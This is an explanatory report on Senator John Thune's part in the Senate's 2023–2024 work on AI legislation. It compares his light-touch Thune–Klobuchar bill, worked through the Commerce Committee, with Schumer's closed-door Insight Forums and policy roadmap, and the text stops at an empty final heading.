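# John Thune's role in Senate AI deliberations and hearings, 2023–2024

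## Thune's Senate posts and the two routes to an AI law

John Thune is a Republican senator from South Dakota who took part in the US Senate's attempt to write a law on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 2024. He was then the second-ranking Republican in the Democratic-controlled Senate. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, gathered senators, executives and researchers in closed meetings and then issued recommendations. Thune worked on his own bill through the Senate Commerce Committee. His main partner was Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat on the same committee. He described his approach as "light-touch", meaning few and narrow rules aimed at the riskiest uses of AI. Neither effort had produced a general AI law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

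### Thune's posts

Thune entered the Senate in 2005 and became his party's whip in January 2019. Each party's senators elect a whip to serve as assistant floor leader. According to the Senate's *Party Leadership* page, whips help the leader track votes on important legislation and often stand in when the leader is away. Thune was majority whip for two years, then minority whip under Mitch McConnell of Kentucky from January 2021 to January 2025.

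Thune also sat on the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, whose work includes consumer protection and internet policy. He had chaired it from 2015 to 2019. Next TV's *Senate Communications Subcommittee Members Named* reported that he then handed the chair to Roger Wicker of Mississippi and took over the Communications Subcommittee in exchange. By 2023 the Democrats had the majority. Maria Cantwell of Washington chaired the full committee, and Ted Cruz of Texas was its ranking member, the most senior senator of the minority party. Thune was an ordinary member of the full committee and ranking member of its Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband, which Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, chaired.

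The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Announces Subcommittee Memberships* also lists Thune on the aviation, surface transportation and tourism subcommittees. It does not list him on the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, chaired by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. This matters when tracing Thune's role in the hearing record because that subcommittee held the September 2023 hearing on AI transparency.

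Thune's interest in AI predated ChatGPT. In 2019 he introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which would make large platforms tell users when a "secret algorithm" chooses what they see and offer them a version without it. He tied the bill to the way platforms "use artificial intelligence and opaque algorithms" to influence behavior (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency*, 2019). Klobuchar had joined as a cosponsor by September 2021, and their later AI bill also includes a duty to notify users, applied to content that generative AI creates. The Commerce Committee approved the older bill again in August 2026 as part of a children's online safety bill (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*, 2026).

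Thune became majority leader in January 2025, after Republicans won back the Senate. They lost it in the November 2026 midterms. Skinner (2026), in *What Trump has said of John Thune as Senate Minority Leader*, reported that Thune's colleagues re-elected him leader without opposition on November 10, so he will lead the minority from January 2027.

### From hearing to floor vote

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that covers its subject. The chair of the committee or subcommittee decides whether to hold a hearing, where outside witnesses testify and senators question them. Hearings produce evidence and attract attention, but they don't change a bill's text.

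Committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate at a meeting called a markup. The chair decides which bills come up and what text members start from, according to *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The starting text is often a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole bill and may already contain changes negotiated by both parties' staff. One-third of the members must attend for the committee to do business. The committee can report a bill, or send it to the full Senate, only if a majority of members is physically present and the yes votes cast in the room outnumber all the no votes, including those cast by proxy.

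The Commerce Committee of 2023–2024 had 14 senators on the Democratic side and 13 Republicans, so those rules required nine members to begin work on a bill and 14 to report it. Any three members can petition for a meeting, and if the chair does not call it within three days, a majority of the committee can. All 13 Republicans would have needed one more signature to call a meeting themselves, and Cantwell would still have had the right to preside. In practice, a Republican who wanted a markup on an AI bill needed Cantwell's agreement.

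A reported bill goes onto the Senate's calendar, where it can sit until the Congress ends. By custom, only the majority leader, or a senator acting for the leader, moves to bring a bill up for debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). The leader first asks for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. A senator can also place a "hold" on a bill, asking their party's floor leader to object on their behalf. If someone objects, the majority leader can still move to take up the bill, but opponents may debate at length, first on that motion and later on the bill itself. Ending that debate takes a cloture vote, which normally needs 60 senators. The vote usually comes two session days after a senator proposes it, and up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow.

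Democrats and the independents who caucused with them held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024. Schumer therefore needed at least nine Republicans to get past a filibuster, so any AI law had to be bipartisan. Floor time mattered nearly as much as votes. Time the Senate spends on one bill is unavailable for others, so the mere threat of extended debate gives a senator bargaining power on all but the most important measures, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A technical bill on AI standards was unlikely to get a week of floor time. Its realistic routes to passage were unanimous consent or inclusion in a larger bill that Congress had to pass.

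Thune's powers came mostly from being a senator rather than from being whip. Like any of his colleagues, he could refuse consent, place a hold, join a filibuster, or try to attach his own text to an unrelated bill. As whip, he also knew how Republican senators were likely to vote and had a standing reason to talk to all of them. That was useful for blocking a Democratic AI bill and, in principle, for finding the votes to pass a bipartisan one. He could not schedule a hearing, put a bill on a markup agenda or call a floor vote, and formally he could do little more than ask for one. When the Commerce Committee approved his bill in July 2024, he publicly asked Schumer to bring it to the floor "as soon as possible" (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024).

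### The leader's forums and the committees' bills

When Schumer set out his plan in June 2023, he argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up with the technology, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, and promised a series of AI Insight Forums instead. Three senators hosted them with him: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat; Todd Young, an Indiana Republican; and Mike Rounds, Thune's fellow South Dakota Republican. Between September and December 2023, this AI Working Group held nine closed-door sessions with executives, academics, union leaders and advocates, on subjects from copyright to doomsday scenarios. On May 15, 2024, the four published their conclusions as a policy roadmap addressed to the Senate's committees. The forums had no power to amend or report a bill, and after the last session Rounds told the press that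 it was time "for the committees to actually step in".

Several committees were already working on AI through "regular order", the senators' term for the path through hearings, markup and floor. On September 12, 2023, the day before the first forum, Hickenlooper's subcommittee and the Judiciary Committee both held AI hearings. That day, Cantwell promised "an open and transparent process" for AI legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the printed record of Hickenlooper's hearing, contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements and their answers to senators' written questions. Thune's bill also followed regular order, and his staff were showing a draft to colleagues by July 2023. Its central idea was that companies with the riskiest systems would test them and certify for themselves that they met government standards.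 Some lawmakers and large companies wanted to require a licence instead.

Some senators took part in both efforts. Young sat on the Commerce Committee while he hosted forums, and Klobuchar and Hickenlooper both attended at least part of the last one. Committees had to turn the forums' recommendations into bills, and committee bills could not reach the floor until Schumer called them up. Schumer could start his own process without Thune's help, but Thune's bill needed Cantwell's cooperation in committee and then Schumer's to reach the floor.

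### The NIST framework and the Biden order

Senators on both routes argued with reference to two documents that already existed or appeared while they worked. The older one came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023, after 18 months of work and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI, in any industry. It lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, among them safety, security, privacy and fairness, and then sorts the work of handling risk under four headings:

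- Govern: decide who in the organization answers for AI risk, and under what policies.
- Map: work out where and how people will use a system, and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks found.
- Manage: rank those risks and act on them.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect companies for compliance. It appealed to legislators because industry had helped write it and some firms were already using it. In April 2023, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who was his subcommittee's ranking member, wrote to technology companies to ask how they were adopting it. Hickenlooper said the replies showed that the framework was helping, but they are weak evidence because the companies were describing their own conduct to senators who might regulate them. Thune's bill would have gone further by requiring companies that deploy AI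 in the most critical areas to perform risk assessments modeled on the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

President Joe Biden signed the second document, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers that the president already has. Much of this one assigned tasks to agencies, including writing a generative AI companion to the NIST framework and guidance on labeling AI-made content. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government call on industry for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with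 more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

Miller recorded that the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group that took part in the ninth forum, objected to the order's exemptions for national security systems. Many Republicans thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act and would slow American companies down, and their party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A statute would have been harder to undo, which is one reason the question of a Senate bill remained open after Biden issued the order.

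### Timeline, July 2023 to November 2024

- July 18, 2023: Axios reports that Thune is circulating a draft AI bill built on self-certification.
- September 12, 2023: Hickenlooper's subcommittee holds its hearing on AI transparency. The same day he and Thune write to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about standards for identifying AI-generated content.
- September 13, 2023: Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich host the first AI Insight Forum.
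- October 30, 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- November 15, 2023: Thune and Klobuchar introduce S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act.
- December 6, 2023: The working group holds the eighth and ninth forums, the last of the series.
- May 15, 2024: The working group publishes its roadmap.
- July 31, 2024: The Commerce Committee approves the Thune–Klobuchar bill.
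- November 13, 2024: Senate Republicans choose Thune as their next leader, by 29 votes to 24 over John Cornyn of Texas on the second ballot.

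## Thune in the Commerce Committee: hearings, a letter and a bill

### Thune at the hearings

Thune apparently did not attend the Commerce Committee's main 2023 hearing on AI rules. Hickenlooper's consumer protection subcommittee, on which Thune did not sit, held it on September 12. The printed record lists ten senators as present, and Thune is not among them. It also contains the witnesses' answers to written questions from six senators. These included Cruz, who was not on the subcommittee's roster either, but not Thune.

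Other senators still mentioned Thune's work on AI. Hickenlooper announced in his opening statement that he and Thune had written to the White House science office that day, and Klobuchar described a bill she was writing with Thune.

Thune also missed his own subcommittee's October 24, 2023, hearing on robocalls, which he had worked with Luján to arrange. Luján said "international obligations" kept Thune away (*Subcommittee Chair Luján's Opening Statement*, 2023). Senators at the hearing discussed AI as a possible defense against scam calls, according to FedScoop's *Senate lawmakers identify AI as potential solution for combating robocalls, scams*.

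On November 14, 2023, Thune questioned witnesses about AI in farming at a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing. He also welcomed one of them, José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University in his home state, according to his office's *Thune Welcomes DSU President Griffiths to Testify at Senate Agriculture Hearing* (2023). Members worried about who would control farm data and whether small farms could afford the technology. Roll Call's *Senators embrace AI on the farm, eye provisions in farm bill* (2023) reported that Thune told the witnesses Congress had to encourage innovation while guarding against excesses, and that he was working on legislation. He introduced his bill the next day.

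Thune spoke about AI at a full Commerce Committee hearing on privacy on July 11, 2024. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). He began by promoting his bill, which he said would protect the public "without requiring a burdensome audit or stamp of approval from the government". He then asked Morgan Reed, president of a trade group for app developers, how a licensing system would affect innovation. Reed said that licensing rewards the companies with the most time and lawyers, and leaves a market with "three, four, maybe five competitors".

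That was the answer Thune wanted, and it came from a witness whose members would have to compete with those large companies. Reed's support for the bill was more guarded. He called Thune's risk-based framework a great idea, but said he was hesitant about AI bills that left out privacy, because the gaps would lead to a patchwork of laws. He also preferred to leave AI to agencies that already knew their fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration, which had been reviewing medical software containing AI for years. Thune replied, correctly, that his bill did not call for a new agency. It would, however, have given the Commerce Department the new job of writing standards and fining companies.

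Thune also asked about privacy law, and Reed agreed that the country needed a single national standard. When Thune asked what would happen to small businesses if individuals could sue under it, Reed said that a bipartisan law would probably have to allow some lawsuits, with safeguards against people who sue only to extract a settlement. Finally, Thune asked Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, how the duties of a developer, which builds an AI system, should differ from those of a deployer, which uses it. Calo said that good legislation makes each party's responsibilities clear, and that his own concern was with whoever used the tool to harm consumers.

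Cantwell, who controlled the markup agenda, gave the most useful response. She praised the "very good concepts" in Thune's proposal and said she hoped to hold a markup soon. The committee approved the bill 20 days later.

### The letter on AI-made content

The September 2023 letter was about a narrower problem than the bill: how people can tell whether a picture, recording or piece of text came from a machine. Hickenlooper and Thune addressed it to Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates research across federal agencies. Seven leading AI companies had recently promised the White House that they would develop watermarks, or digital tags, for AI-generated content. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2023) published, the senators asked:

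- what research or pilot projects the government had under way or planned on certifying AI-made works and tracing where content came from, and whether outside experts would take part;
- how to stop people from removing, altering or counterfeiting watermarks;
- how watermarking would differ for audio, video, text and images;
- whether particular groups, such as educators and digital media creators, would need their own systems;
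- how the office was working with other agencies to teach consumers about authenticity.

The second question was probably the hardest. A watermark that a scammer can remove or forge doesn't protect anyone, and may make people trust a fake that lacks one.

*Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, presented the letter as a call for the White House to develop federal standards for AI. The letter itself was milder. The two senators asked for information and urged the government to invest in research and build agreement on methods, but proposed no legal duty for companies.

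Thune's bill soon addressed the same subject. It would have given NIST 180 days to start research on watermarks and other ways of recording where content came from. NIST would also have run a pilot program at one or two federal agencies to attach such information to the government's own digital content. Hickenlooper became a cosponsor.

### From the July draft to the November bill

The draft that Thune's staff circulated in July 2023 was in some ways stricter than the bill he introduced. It required companies with the riskiest AI systems to self-certify that they met government safety standards, and companies with high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to self-certify under a separate impact assessment. Thune's communications director told Axios that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks than licensing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust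 officer, praised the draft's focus on industry taking responsibility.

Klobuchar had become the lead Democrat by the time FedScoop's *Top Republican working on 'light touch' AI bill* described a later draft. That draft had more on content authenticity, the government's own use of AI, and penalties. A Senate source told FedScoop that Thune wanted "a substantive result, not a messaging bill", meaning a bill that could pass, not just make a political point.

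Thune introduced S. 3312 on November 15, and the Congressional Record (2023) printed its full text. The bill no longer required any certification for high-impact systems, only reports to the Commerce Department. It also narrowed the top category. The July draft, as Axios described it, included any system that affected constitutional rights. Under the November text, a system had to operate in one of three named areas and also pose a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or safety.

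The bill had three sponsors from each party, all members of the Commerce Committee: Republicans Thune, Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, and Democrats Klobuchar, Hickenlooper and Luján. *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), from Thune's office, quotes Thune as saying that the bill would "limit government intervention", while Klobuchar said that "our laws need to keep up" and called the bill one step of many. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, had joined the sponsors by July 2024.

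### What companies would have had to do

The broadest duty applied to websites and apps. A platform that used generative AI to create content it showed users had to tell them so clearly before they interacted with that content. It could let users choose to see the notice only the first time. A platform was exempt only if its owner had no more than 500 employees, averaged under $50 million in annual receipts and handled personal data on fewer than a million people. A 20-person startup with two million registered users would have had to comply.

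The bill would have given a platform 15 days to fix a breach before the Commerce Department could take enforcement action. It is unclear what fine a platform would have faced, because the bill's penalty clause covers only companies that deploy high-impact or critical-impact systems.

Those two categories depended on a system's actual or intended use rather than how powerful it was. Both excluded systems used solely by the Defense Department or intelligence agencies, and both required a significant risk, which the bill defined as a combination of severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting risk of harm to individuals.

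#### A hiring tool

Suppose a large retailer buys a program to screen job applicants and runs it on its own computers. Employment is on the bill's high-impact list, so the retailer, as the deployer, would have to send the Commerce Department a report before using the program and another every year. The report would cover the program's purpose, the data it takes in, and how the retailer tested it and would monitor it. The developer would have to give the retailer the information it needed, including an overview of the training data and the program's known limitations.

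If the retailer did not file a report, the department would order it to do so. If the retailer still had not filed after 15 days, the department could fine it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The retailer could leave trade secrets and confidential business information out of the report. It would not have to tell applicants about the program, and the department would not have to publish the report.

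The section set no standard of accuracy or fairness. A retailer that honestly reported using a poor screening tool would have met its duty under the section, although existing discrimination laws would still have applied. NIST would have recommended ways for federal agencies to oversee such tools in their own fields. Each agency would have had 90 days to say whether it would adopt the recommendations, and could have refused if it gave reasons.

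The retailer might even have argued that the tool was not high-impact. To qualify, a system had to pose a risk to safety or to constitutional rights, and the Constitution mainly restrains governments. Applicants who face discrimination from a private employer usually rely on statutes such as the Civil Rights Act. A general chatbot that a manager used to rank résumés would probably not have qualified either, because the definition covered only systems developed specifically to make such decisions.

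#### A power-grid controller

Suppose a utility installs an AI system that reroutes electricity and cuts off customers to prevent overloads. Managing critical infrastructure is one of the three critical-impact areas, along with criminal justice and collecting people's biometric data without their consent. If the system also posed a significant risk, the utility would have to assess it under the NIST framework at least 30 days before release and update the assessment at least every two years.

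The utility would then have 90 days to report the assessment to the Commerce Department. A company that finished its assessment 30 days before release could file the report two months after release. The department could ask for more information but could not block the system based on the report. The timetable also suits a grid controller poorly, because it runs from the date a company makes a system "publicly available", and a utility might never offer its controller to the public.

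Certification would have come later, in four steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department sets up an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including consumer advocates.
2. Within a year, the department writes a plan for certification and sends it to the committee and to Congress. The July draft and Thune's press release both described a five-year plan, but the introduced text calls for a three-year one.
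3. The department issues standards for testing and evaluating critical-impact systems, after the committee reviews them and the public comments. They normally take effect between six months and a year after that.
4. The utility certifies to the department that its controller meets the standards.

No outside auditor had to check the utility's certificate, but the utility could not issue one that it would have known, with reasonable care, was materially false or misleading. If it later found that the controller fell short, it had to tell the department without undue delay, fix the problem and file a report within ten days. The fines were the same as for the hiring tool, and the department could ban a company that intentionally broke the law from deploying a critical-impact system.

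The utility could also apply for a temporary exemption from a standard. The department would have to invite public comment, and could grant the exemption only if it served the public interest and helped the utility develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe as the standard required.

The definition of significant risk is a bigger problem here than the exemptions. A faulty controller might have a very small chance of blacking out a region for weeks. That harm would be severe and long-lasting but not highly probable, so the definition, read literally, might have excluded the controller from a category that seems intended for it.

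### The case for a light touch

Thune explained the bill to the full Senate on November 28, 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Thune (2023) argued that American internet companies had grown so fast largely because the government had regulated them lightly, and that Congress should treat AI the same way. He offered no evidence that light regulation caused the growth, but his own Filter Bubble Transparency Act, on undisclosed algorithms, suggests he thought this approach had left at least one problem unsolved. The AI bill's notice rule would have addressed a similar problem much earlier in the technology's development.

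He also warned that falling behind China in AI could put the country at a serious disadvantage in national defense. Since the bill already exempted purely military and intelligence systems, this was mainly an argument for sparing commercial companies whose technology the armed forces might later use. It is a reason to keep compliance costs low, but not evidence that licensing or outside audits would slow those companies enough to matter.

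Thune objected to Biden's executive order partly because of its reach, saying that it empowered agencies to regulate all AI systems, even "the algorithms that recommend our next movie on Netflix". That overstated its immediate effect, because the reporting and testing requirements applied to developers of the most powerful models. He also said that a new administration might well reverse the order, leaving companies uncertain about the rules, and Trump did revoke it less than 14 months after the speech.

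Thune also called the European Union's approach "heavyhanded," without giving details. The EU's AI law, then in final negotiations, also sorted systems by risk and placed hiring tools and critical infrastructure in its high-risk group. The two proposals differed more in how much they required of companies than in which uses they singled out.

The bill's text does not match Thune's statement that its two-tier system responded "directly and narrowly" to the recent leap in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A modest credit-scoring program could have counted as high-impact, while the most capable chatbot would have had to follow only the notice rule unless someone used it in a critical area.

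### Was the bill premature?

*Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, from R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, gave the bill qualified support. R Street liked the combination of voluntary best practices and some enforcement, and thought the bill a more realistic starting point than the licensing plan of Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. But it worried that the Commerce Department might add requirements until self-certification became licensing in practice. It also noted that the bill did not specify who would be responsible for open-source systems, which many people modify, and did not override the growing number of state AI laws.

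An analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of another Washington think tank, was more critical. In remarks that R Street quoted, she wrote that the bill "is jumping the gun" by setting standards before anyone understood what different sectors needed. She also thought its critical-impact rules imposed a method from defense on civilian systems and that their scope was "incredibly broad".

The objection that the bill was too broad is weak, because few systems would have met its definition of significant risk. The complaint about defense is also weaker than it sounds, because NIST's civilian framework already recommended the same kind of testing.

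The bill only partly answers the question of timing. The Commerce Department had to send its plan to Congress and the advisory committee, then hear from the committee and the public on each standard before issuing it. It could not enforce certification until a standard existed. But the plan was due within a year, whether or not the department understood the sectors by then. The bill is also inconsistent about whether the department had to issue standards at all. The plan had to include a process for deciding whether standards were appropriate, yet another clause said the department "shall issue" them. These delays also did not help companies with high-impact systems, because their reporting duty had no phase-in period.

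Her point about sectors is the strongest. NIST's advice on high-impact systems would have had to be specific to each field, but a single department would have written the binding standards for power grids, policing and biometric identification. That department would have had to tailor each standard to the type of system and consult interested parties, but it could have chosen which other agencies to consult.

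The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the bill too weak. It wanted to add advanced general-purpose AI to the critical-impact category, end companies' right to fix violations before facing penalties, and let the Commerce Department block systems that posed an unacceptable risk. It also wanted the maximum fine to rise with a company's gross receipts, since $300,000 would be trivial for the largest AI developers.

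## Schumer's forums and roadmap against Thune's committee route

### Schumer's case for a new process

Schumer began in spring 2023 with broad aims rather than a bill. Axios' *Schumer lays groundwork for Congress to regulate AI* (2023) reported that he wanted companies to disclose the source of their data, explain how a system arrives at its responses, and set strong ethical boundaries. Many experts wanted regulation to go much further.

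In May 2023, Schumer said AI was a difficult subject for Congress because it was "so vast and changing so quickly", according to Michigan Public (2023). He met Heinrich, Rounds and Young that month, and the four agreed that any plan had to be bipartisan and could not take too long, as BTPM's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023) reported.

Schumer set out his full argument on June 21. He argued that Congress knew very little about AI and moved too slowly to keep up with it. "In many ways, we're starting from scratch," he said, as quoted by Jalonick (2023) in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new," he said in remarks quoted in 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*. He proposed putting experts in a room together so that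 senators could learn from their arguments. In the same speech, he encouraged committee chairs to start drafting proposals with the senior Republicans rather than asking them to wait.

The working group's four senators later added in their roadmap that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Thune's own bill supports their point. All its sponsors sat on the Commerce Committee, but it covered criminal justice, credit and housing, which are mostly the business of the Judiciary and Banking committees.

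The speed argument is weaker because Schumer's process was also slow. In July 2023 he predicted a legislative package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Ten months later, the working group published recommendations without bill text.

### The nine forums

The working group held three closed briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. The forums followed in the autumn:

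- September 13: an opening session with the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with union and civil rights leaders.
- October 24: innovation.
- November 1: AI and the workforce, and high-impact uses.
- Later sessions in November: elections, and privacy and liability, then transparency and copyright on November 29.
- December 6: catastrophic risks in the morning, then national security.

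The four hosts moderated the forums and invited every senator. More than 150 experts took part. Schumer promised "balance" in his opening remarks, but companies had a large share of the seats. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. The national security session had 21 guests, including two from civil society groups and one from a union.

At the eighth forum, for example, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to state, in 30 seconds or less, their probabilities that advanced AI would end in disaster and that it would turn out well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, saying that doom was a decision problem and not something to forecast like the weather. Russell told Miller that several guests had put the risk at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with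 a financial interest in the answer. The Senate released no transcript, so nobody outside the room can check his account.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected to closed meetings in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the format gave technology executives extraordinary access while the public could not assess what they were saying. The roadmap's appendix names the participants and links to their written statements, but it has no record of the discussion. José-Marie Griffiths, the university president from South Dakota, spoke at the workforce forum on November 1 and testified before the Agriculture Committee on November 14, but the public could hear what senators asked her only at the committee hearing.

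Meeting in private may have helped the forums' participants agree. The working group said it wanted an "unvarnished discussion", and Young said in late November that he had heard less disagreement about the role of government than he expected. Outsiders cannot tell whether the privacy or the guest list produced that agreement.

### What the roadmap recommended

The first and longest section of the roadmap, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024, covers funding. The four senators wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. They also asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and that target. Jalonick (2024), in *Senators urge $32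 billion in emergency spending on AI*, gave the figure as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap says "per year".

On regulation, the senators mostly told committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" issues. They supported a federal privacy law, wanted standards for AI in critical infrastructure, and suggested legislation to ban social scoring, the use of AI to rate citizens' behavior. They left open whether Congress should make AI companies liable for harm and when it should require tests before a model's release.

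The roadmap's recommendations do not mention the Thune–Klobuchar bill, although they cite six other Senate bills by number, including one to give researchers access to computing power and one to measure automation's effect on jobs. The omission is noticeable where the senators urge committees to agree on shared definitions of key terms, because Thune's bill had been public for six months and already defined generative, high-impact and critical-impact AI. The senators did not explain how they chose which bills to cite, so the omission is not evidence of a snub.

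Much of the bill's subject matter does appear in the roadmap, in looser form:

| Subject | Thune–Klobuchar bill | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems need rules | Those in listed high-risk uses | Mainly those with dangerous capabilities, with case-by-case rules for high-risk uses |
| Critical infrastructure | The Commerce Department writes standards and companies certify that they meet them | Committees should develop legislation on standards |
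| Telling users about AI | Large internet platforms must tell users about AI-generated content | Committees should consider rules and best practices on disclosure |
| Tracing where content came from | NIST does research and runs a federal pilot | Committees should consider incentives for makers of software, cameras and microphones |
| Public education | A working group recommends voluntary industry efforts | Committees should consider a public awareness campaign |
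| Testing | Companies assess critical-impact systems before release | Companies should test systems and hold back any that fail industry standards |

Labels, provenance and critical infrastructure were common topics in 2023, and the forums covered all of them, so these overlaps do not show that the working group borrowed from Thune. The main difference is in the first row of the table. The working group had heard proposals to sort systems by use, as Thune did, and by technical measures such as computing power. It recommended sorting them by capabilities, which would cover a powerful general-purpose model before anyone had put it to a risky use.

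### Thune's case for regular order

Thune commented on Schumer's effort on September 20, 2023, a week after the first forum. He said his bill would be "a good marker", unlike the "more heavy-handed regulatory approaches" he suspected would come from "Sen. Schumer and others", according to Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill*. In the Senate, a marker is a bill that sets out a position for later bargaining. Schumer's spokesperson, Allison Biasotti, replied that Schumer "does not view AI reforms as a partisan issue" and thought only bipartisan action could work.

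Klobuchar was impatient for a different reason. She wanted rules for the systems that decide credit ratings and otherwise affect people's lives, and told Politico that Congress "just can't wait." She and Thune expected to introduce their bill that week or the next, but didn't do so for another eight weeks.

On November 28, the day before the seventh forum, Thune told the Senate that a law on such a large subject needed "the deliberation of the committee process" and should follow regular order. He promised to work for action in the Commerce Committee "in the coming months". He did not mention the forums, and the only reason he gave was the importance of the subject. He could have cited good reasons for using a committee, which works on an actual text that senators can amend and usually holds its hearings and votes in public. However, the Commerce Committee took eight months to reach a vote,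 so the committee route was no faster than Schumer's.

Thune also said that his bill would not rush the country into regulation before Congress had "a clear idea" of what needed regulating. Schumer could have defended his forums with much the same argument. But Schumer wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote a law, while Thune's bill would have set a framework first and had the Commerce Department work out the technical standards afterward.

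Miller listed the senators, other than the hosts, who attended the last three forums, and Thune is not among them. It is unconfirmed whether he attended any of the first six. His absence from the later ones means little because few senators came: five on November 29, then two at the session on catastrophic risks and five at the one on national security, both held on the same day. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana was the only Republican among them. Klobuchar attended on both days.

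Thune's opinion of the roadmap is also unknown. His office's statement on the committee vote that July does not mention the roadmap.

### Was Schumer's plan heavy-handed?

Thune had some grounds for his prediction. A week earlier, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer had said that "Government must play a role in requiring these safeguards", because some companies would always behave badly whatever the others promised. Thune had also spoken of Schumer "and others", which would fit Blumenthal and Hawley, who were already promoting a licensing plan.

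But the roadmap did not turn out as Thune had predicted. It proposed no license, no new regulator and no fines. Thune's bill was in one respect stricter, because it would have created legal duties and penalties, while the working group left nearly all such decisions to committees. Critics on the other side complained that the roadmap was too weak. Hickok and Rotenberg write that it emphasized funding and had little about guardrails. Their criticism is somewhat unfair, since the roadmap has a whole section on AI risks, but it is right about the roadmap's priorities and lack of firm commitments.

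The roadmap is imperfect evidence of what Schumer wanted, because two of the four senators who wrote it were Republicans and it lists only what all four could accept. Schumer alone might have endorsed something stricter. He published no such plan during the forums, so Thune's suspicion about his private preferences has been neither proven nor disproven.

### Rivals or stages?

Schumer presented the forums as a first stage. He told the opening session, a week before Thune's remarks to Politico, that once senators had listened and learned, "we will rely on our committees to lead the way". The working group's stated aim in the roadmap was to "complement" the committees, and the roadmap leaves almost all the lawmaking to them. In November, Thune called for regular order, which, on paper, Schumer had already promised.

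The two efforts competed for attention and influence over the agenda. A senator with a finished bill had little to gain from a long period of listening, and Thune introduced his while the forums were still running. The roadmap didn't name the bill as one for the Commerce Committee to take up, which could have helped him. The committee approved the bill 11 weeks after the roadmap appeared, but there is no evidence that Cantwell had been waiting for the roadmap or that it persuaded her to act.

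On the day of the July 2024 committee vote, Thune publicly urged Schumer to "prioritize AI transparency legislation" and schedule a floor vote, according to his office. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

Hickok and Rotenberg recall that Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on bipartisan AI legislation, but they don't say whether the talks included Thune's bill. They partly blame Schumer's closed-door meetings, arguing that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. Thune's bill counts against that explanation, because it failed along with the rest even though its text was public, a committee had approved it and senators had held open hearings on the same issues.

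### Thune's turn to control the floor

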